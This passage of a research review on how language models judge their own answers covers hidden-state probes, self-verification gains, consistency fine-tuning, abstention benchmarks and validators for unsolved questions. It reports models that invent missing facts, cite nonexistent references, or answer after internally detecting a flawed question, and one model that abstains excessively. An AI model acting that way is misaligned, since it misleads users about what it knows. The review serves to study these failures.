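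The probe also transfers poorly when trained only on TruthfulQA, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on SciQ, CSQA and FEVER. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. That suggests a more general signal of correctness, but the tests used the ordinary questions where P(True) already does well for Qwen2 7B, so they don't show that a probe trained without examples of misconceptions can detect them.

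Cho and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of Qwen2 7B along the probe's direction while it answered 617 other TruthfulQA questions. Pushing towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore somewhat influences what the model writes, but pushing towards "correct" left most of the errors in place.

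### Information that does not reach the answer

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, August 2026) gives a clearer case of information that a model contains but does not express in its output. The study gave multi-step arithmetic problems to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one. It tested one model both with and without extended reasoning, which made five set-ups in total. In all five, a probe separated contexts containing the wrong result from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98.

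The models' replies gave almost no sign of this. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 replies. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the scores fell at two extreme values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable. Telling the models to recheck their work produced no clear net gain in accuracy.

The probe didn't predict which problems would end in a wrong answer either, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. This is partly because it was trained to detect wrong intermediate results. It gives nearly every corrupted problem a high score, which leaves little room to distinguish the problems the model recovers from and those it doesn't. An internal signal of an error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the final answer is wrong.

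These arithmetic errors also differ from repeated factual errors because the prompt contains evidence against them, since a planted result contradicts the calculation around it. A misconception, however, may fit everything else the model has learned. The study therefore shows that a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect information in its hidden states, but not that the hidden states contain such information for every falsehood the model has learned.

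### Whether a model rejects its own repeated errors

The most direct test would collect answers that appear in nearly all of a model's samples, ask the model to judge them, and compare how often it rejects the wrong and right ones. The audit, Cho and colleagues' experiments and the judging studies discussed earlier don't report these rejection rates. Samanta and colleagues found that a single check rejected 68% of a model's wrong answers, but that figure covers both repeated errors and answers that would have changed on another sample.

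The audit compared signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. P(True) had a rank correlation of 0.19 with correctness (95% interval −0.10 to 0.45), compared with 0.31 for sampling consistency. Averaging the ranks from different signals lowered AURC to 0.37, from 0.44 for consistency alone (lower is better). The signals may therefore complement each other, but the sample is too small to establish this, and the audit doesn't split the results by level of agreement.

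Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide broader evidence on models judging their own mistakes. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and let the judge reason before each verdict. Their main measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Kadavath and colleagues compared the same two shares. The gain approximates the improvement from resampling until the judge accepts an answer. When the model repeats an error, however, resampling mostly produces the same answer, so finding a better one may take a very long time even if the judge rejects the error every time.

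Among the 21 models trained to follow instructions or reason, those that solved more problems also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and more accurate models didn't gain more from it. Gains were larger for maths and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model can check a proposed Sudoku solution against the rules, but checking the capital of Australia requires the same knowledge as naming it. Many repeated errors are probably factual.

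Two mechanisms could explain why stronger models accept more of their own errors. They may favour answers that resemble their own reasoning, as Lu and colleagues propose. Or they may already have caught the easier errors while solving the problem, leaving those they can't recognise. Lu and colleagues also find some support for this second explanation. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Asking a model to judge its answer adds less information if the answer has already passed the model's own checks.

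### Judges from other model families

A model from another family may not have learned the same falsehood. Lu and colleagues found that gains were largest when the judge and the solver came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when they were the same model. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Among judges from other families, greater similarity also meant smaller gains.

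Part of the difference in gains could come from how judges and solvers were paired. A judge that solves 90% of problems can raise its own accuracy by at most 10 points, but it can raise the accuracy of a solver that gets 50% right by up to 50 points. When a strong model judges other families, the solvers are often weaker and probably make cruder mistakes. A fairer test would have a model and an equally capable model from another family judge the same set of the first model's repeated answers, both right and wrong.

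In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging answers from other model families. For Qwen3, solver accuracy rose by 35.4% on average, but the gain from self-verification fell.

Different families also share many errors. In the audit's comparison on 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model often chose the same wrong option:

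| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | Same option expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance rate accounts for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. On the shared errors, both companies' models tended to be highly self-consistent, so high consistency in two model families doesn't guarantee a correct answer. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, though faulty answer keys could explain some of those misses.

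Disagreement between model families can still help expose errors, even when the models share many of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy in the audit implies that it was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on 10, so it disagreed with GPT-4.1 on about 14 of the 24 errors. Sonnet's accuracy suggests that it disagreed on only about three of the 22 questions that GPT-4.1 got right. Disagreement would then detect GPT-4.1's errors with an AUROC of about 0.72. This estimate is a rough reconstruction from a few questions.

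A larger survey of more than 350 models, by Kim and colleagues (cited by Zhang and colleagues), also found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. Asking a second model to judge the first model's answer is also a different test from comparing the answers each model gives on its own. A judge shown "Sydney" may accept it even if it would have answered "Canberra" on its own.

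### Training for agreement

Li and colleagues' consistency fine-tuning aims to train away disagreement between the two modes. A model answers questions and judges its answers, and the method keeps only the pairs of answer and verdict in which the two modes agree. It then trains the model to produce both parts of those pairs. The process can be repeated with the improved model, and nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong.

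With Alpaca-30B, average consistency over six tasks rose from 60% to 93%. The quality of the generated answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of the judgments by 6.3%. The method works because answers that the model both generates and endorses are more likely to be right. But the filter also keeps every wrong answer that the model endorses, and training then reinforces both the answer and the endorsement. The "Nairobi" equilibrium of the consensus game shows that requiring agreement doesn't by itself favour right answers over wrong ones.

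Both modes can become more accurate while agreement between them becomes less useful for finding errors. Consider an invented model that answers 100 questions before and after such training:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Judge's accuracy | AUROC of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 65% | 77% | 0.75 |
| After | 73 of 74 | 20 of 26 | 93% | 79% | 0.61 |

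After training, the model got more answers right, and its judge was right slightly more often. But the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 86% to 78%. The judge rejected 21 of 30 wrong answers before training and only six of 26 afterwards. Most of its improvement came from accepting right answers that it used to reject.

Li and colleagues' averages can't show whether this happened to Alpaca, because the judge's accuracy could have risen by 6.3% whether it rejected more wrong answers or fewer. *RankAlign* provides some evidence of the danger. Training its judge to follow the generator's ranking sharply raised the correlation between the two but slightly reduced the judge's AUROC.

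Agreement could also become less informative because the model has improved. Suppose the model originally gave the wrong capital for Australia but correctly judged that it was Canberra, and training then taught it to generate the right answer. That would remove an error that judging could catch. The remaining errors would tend to be those that the model both generates and endorses.

To separate these explanations, researchers could have the judge grade the same set of old answers before and after training. If the trained judge accepts wrong answers that it used to reject, training has weakened it. If it still rejects them but the generator no longer produces them, the generator has learned from the judge. The researchers would also need a comparison model trained on the same number of pairs without the consistency filter, since practice with the format alone could change the verdicts.

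To measure how training affects the confidence signal, researchers could grade new answers from each version of the model and fit regressions that predict correctness from sampling consistency, with and without the judge's score. If adding the judge's score improves the predictions less after training, and the number of unanimous, endorsed errors grows, then training has made the model more consistent but its mistakes harder to detect.

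## Known unknowns: questions the model cannot answer

The best reply to a known unknown is usually to decline, ask for missing information or correct the question. A model may be unable to answer because it never learned the relevant fact, because the question has no answer, or because nobody has answered it yet. Sampling and judging behave differently in each case.

### Facts the model never learned

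If a researcher's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can only guess. If it guesses evenly among 365 days, ten samples will all differ 88% of the time, so semantic entropy will be near its maximum. A sensible judge gives each date a P(True) of about 1/365. Both signals indicate that the answer is unreliable, but the judge adds almost nothing to the samples because it has no more information than the generator. Davidson and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their models could neither produce nor judge facts with little coverage in the training data.

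Sampling is less reliable when there are few possible answers, because a model may repeat the same guess even when it has no information about the answer. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested four models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, all of which had answers. When Qwen2.5-0.5B got one question wrong, its five samples were D, A, B, D and C, so its semantic entropy was high. But Gemma3-1B had near-zero semantic entropy on all five sets of questions, even though it got 35% to 60% of the questions in each set wrong.

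These figures are rough because each test had only 20 to 50 questions. The same small model scored 70% in one run of a benchmark and 40% in another run. Mudgal reports that the models gave nearly every token a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong. Probabilities that high are hard to reconcile with five samples that include four different letters, so they may be an artefact of how Mudgal computed them. Mudgal didn't ask the models to judge their answers, so the study can't show whether Gemma3-1B would have rejected any of its repeated errors.

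Questions about facts that changed after the training data ended are harder still. A model may name the previous holder of an office in every sample and judge that name correct, because its training data supports that answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that answered more accurately were worse at abstaining on questions of this kind.

### Questions with no answer

A question may lack an answer because it leaves out something essential or assumes something false. When a model answers such a question instead of abstaining, *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) views it as answering a different question from the one the user asked. For instance, the model invents the missing detail or accepts the false assumption as true.

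If a question asks how much Prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg but omits the dog's weight, a model that always assumes 20 kg will generate 100 mg in every sample and judge that answer correct. The agreement then shows only that generation and judging rely on the same unfounded assumption.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model had to work out how much someone would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement. The model used a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. The test set consists of altered competition problems, so a model might recall a missing number from the original version and could then use the same number in every sample.

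The judge can be more useful when a question has a false premise. If someone asks when Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a good judge will reject every year the model proposes, because he won only one. Rejection of every plausible year suggests a problem with the question, whereas a single rejection could mean only that the year is wrong. Top-choice match and score correlation don't capture these rejections, since a judge that accepts none of the years can still rank them as the generator does.

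### Questions nobody has answered

An unsolved problem may well have an answer, but neither the model nor its training data contains an accepted one. When asked whether a famous conjecture is true, the model may answer "yes" in every sample and judge that answer correct, because most mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true. High agreement would then reflect expert opinion rather than a proof.

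Judging is potentially more informative when the model attempts a full proof than when it guesses a birthday it never learned, because a reader can sometimes find a false step in a proof without being able to write a correct one. Counting matches among ten attempted proofs is not very informative, since the proofs will differ whether or not any of them is valid.

### A model that always says "I don't know"

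Suppose a model replies "I don't know" in all ten samples. Its sampling consistency is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0. When the model is asked whether this reply is correct, P(True) is 0.97, so the judge accepts it. "I don't know" may well be the top choice in both generation and judging. All these measures indicate low uncertainty, even though the model hasn't answered the question.

The verdict is also ambiguous. "True" could mean that the model doesn't know the answer, that nobody does, or that the model was right to decline. Only the last would make the reply a good one, and the model can be wrong to decline even when it doesn't know the answer itself, because the user may have supplied a document that contains it.

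Such replies can distort a study of agreement. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and agreement separates them with an AUROC of 0.80. It also says "I don't know" to 20 more questions, with higher agreement than for any of its answers. The AUROC then depends on how the researcher marks those 20 replies:

| How the researcher marks "I don't know" | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|
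| Leaves it out | 0.80 |
| Wrong, because it doesn't answer the question | 0.40 |
| Right, because the question is unanswerable | 0.85 |

It is clearer to measure agreement only on replies that attempt an answer, and to report separately how often the model declines and whether it was right to.

### P(IK), a judgment of the question

P(IK) is a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question, made before anyone proposes an answer. To train models to predict it, Kadavath and colleagues had a model generate 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, and a program marked them. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know", which made the target probability 20/30, or about 0.67. The researchers added a small output layer, called a value head, that turns the model's internal state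 at the end of the question into a probability. They then trained the whole model, including this layer, to predict the labels.

Because this target is the same for all 30 answers, P(IK), like semantic entropy, scores the question as a whole and can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. But after training, a system can compute P(IK) without generating an answer and use it to decide whether to attempt the question or look something up.

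The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model. They measure how well P(IK) separates two groups of questions, those that the model gets right in more than half of its samples and those that it doesn't, so they aren't comparable with AUROCs for individual answers.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, missing words, arithmetic and code |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
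| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words (Lambada) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the missing-word task, where the model gave low scores to almost everything. The rise from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on, suggests that more varied training also helps on new tasks. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

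P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although its training used no such material. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints towards the solution of maths problems also raised P(IK), but hints that led to a wrong answer raised it too, to a lesser degree.

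A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On trivia questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On those that only B got right, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the difference of about 0.06 is small.

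P(IK) also does not strictly measure knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it has not learned what "composite" means.

The definition of P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, becomes unclear when a question has no answer. For example, a model asked for a dog's drug dose without being told the dog's weight might always reply "I need the dog's weight." P(IK) should be 1 if the grader accepts that reply and 0 if only a dose counts. The trivia questions used for training all had answers, so the training didn't teach the model to recognise questions without one.

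### Tests of recognising unanswerable questions

Early tests used questions that have no known answer. These included the "known unknowns" task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and two question sets from 2023, SelfAware by Yin and colleagues and another by Amayuelas and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues included the BIG-bench task and Amayuelas and colleagues' questions among the 20 datasets of AbstentionBench. They found that models had become nearly perfect on the BIG-bench task, but the same models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with key details missing. Success on obviously unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle unanswerable questions that look ordinary.

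The 20 models in that study, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are now old. Kirichenko and colleagues' most influential finding is that, on questions where models should abstain, two reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. The drop occurred even in maths and science, where reasoning training had made their answers more accurate. One likely reason is that this training rewards correct final answers, so the model gets little practice with problems that have none. The automatic grader that identified abstentions was right on 88% of a sample checked by hand.

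Much newer models still have trouble noticing when none of the options is right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had four options plus "I abstain from answering". In a second version, the researchers replaced the right option with another wrong one. A model that knew the subject and judged each option separately would reject all four and abstain.

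Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). Astra abstained on 63% of questions even when the right option was present, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Astra's abstention has an AUROC of only about 0.56 as a signal that the right option is missing.

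The benchmark's summary scores also favor excessive abstention. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.50 for overall accuracy and 0.67 for abstention F1, which combines how often abstentions are appropriate with how often the model avoids wrong answers. Astra had the best scores of the eight models, at 0.54 and 0.62, so the program would beat all eight on abstention F1.

Wilcox and colleagues count abstention as false whenever the right option is present. This is harsh on a model that never learned the finding and declines to guess. The questions are answerable in both versions, so the test does not separate ignorance of Arctic science from failure to notice that no option is right.

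### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Reasoning models sometimes detect that a question is flawed but answer it anyway. Liu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they either made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

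The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model said "I don't know" at some point. It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem. These explanations are weaker evidence of recognition, because a prompt that asks why a question is unanswerable reveals that it is. Linear classifiers that read the models' internal states provide better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, most of them distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

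Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained two open models on problems with missing premises, then measured how often each model's reasoning mentioned the missing information and how often its final reply declined to answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of unanswerable problems but declined to answer only 63.6%. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%.

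These rates give a rough estimate of how many unsupported answers a judge might catch. The Qwen model answered 36.4% of the unanswerable problems. In at least 14.2% of all the unanswerable problems, it must have detected the flaw and answered anyway, so at least 39% of its unsupported answers came after it had detected the flaw. For the DeepSeek model, the minimum is 25%. If a separate verdict drew on the same recognition, it could reject these answers even when every sample agreed.

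None of these studies tests that possibility directly, by asking a model to judge its own answers to unanswerable questions and checking whether the verdicts improve on sampling consistency. It is also unclear how many good answers such a judge would reject. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts expressed in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were on questions that had answers. Reasoning models often write "wait" while solving ordinary problems. The judge's prompt should probably ask first whether the question can be answered, because "Is 100 mg correct?" invites the judge to assume a weight too.

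In Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first labels the question "answerable" or "unanswerable", then either solves it or stops and declines to answer. After training, the model declined nearly every time it had identified missing information.

Part of the training reward is for agreement between the model's label and its final reply. The model earns it by labelling a question unanswerable and declining, or by labelling it answerable and giving any answer, right or wrong. A model that labelled every question unanswerable and declined them all would always earn this part, so another part deducts a point for declining a question that has an answer. Because the model is trained to make its label and reply agree, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the label is right.

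### Validating answers to unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the *UQ* benchmark from 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose questions with many views and votes, mostly in maths, science and technology. Some may be unsolved only because no expert tried to answer them. Since there are no known answers to compare with, language models screen the proposed answers and human experts check those that pass.

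The main screening procedure, which the researchers call a validator, has three stages. A model first works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the actual question, then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model repeats each check three times, and a single objection rejects the answer. Comparing the questions could catch an answer that silently changes the problem.

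Nie and colleagues tested their validators on very hard exam questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of these correctly but was right 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. As models became more capable, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering.

The two accuracies aren't directly comparable. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no verdicts right but almost none of the open questions. The published rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers the researchers used to compare validators were right. A validator that rejected everything would therefore have scored 87%, higher than any they tried. The table shows some of their results recalculated as separate rates for right and wrong answers.

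| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 11% | 13% | 0.51 |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 13% | 14% | 0.55 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 55% | 21% | 0.67 |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 89% | 31% | 0.62 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 25% | 94% | 40% | 0.60 |

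With the simple prompt, o3 was clearly better than o3-mini at telling right answers from wrong ones, so judging seems to improve with capability within that family. The three-stage procedure made o3 much stricter but didn't improve its AUROC. Strictness is still useful when experts have little time, because fewer wrong answers reach them. But 60% of the answers accepted by the strictest validator in the table were wrong.

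Simple validators tended to overrate answers from their own model or from models by the same developer. The three-stage procedure with o3 largely removed this bias. Models that answered better weren't always better judges. For example, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately with the simple prompt.

Answers to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions passed the three-stage validator. The best model, o3-pro, passed on 75. By 22 September 2025, experts had checked 91 of the 144 questions and found right answers to ten, six of them in maths. Wrong answers are overrepresented among the checked questions because an error is easier to demonstrate than a correct solution. The share of the 144 questions with a right answer could be from 7% to 44%, depending on the 53 unchecked ones.

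Nie and colleagues don't compare the validator with sampling consistency, so the ten successes don't show how much judging adds beyond checking whether repeated answers agree. A common reason answers failed was that they cited references that don't exist. The validator missed these because its models couldn't search the web, and rereading an answer doesn't reveal whether a plausible reference is real.
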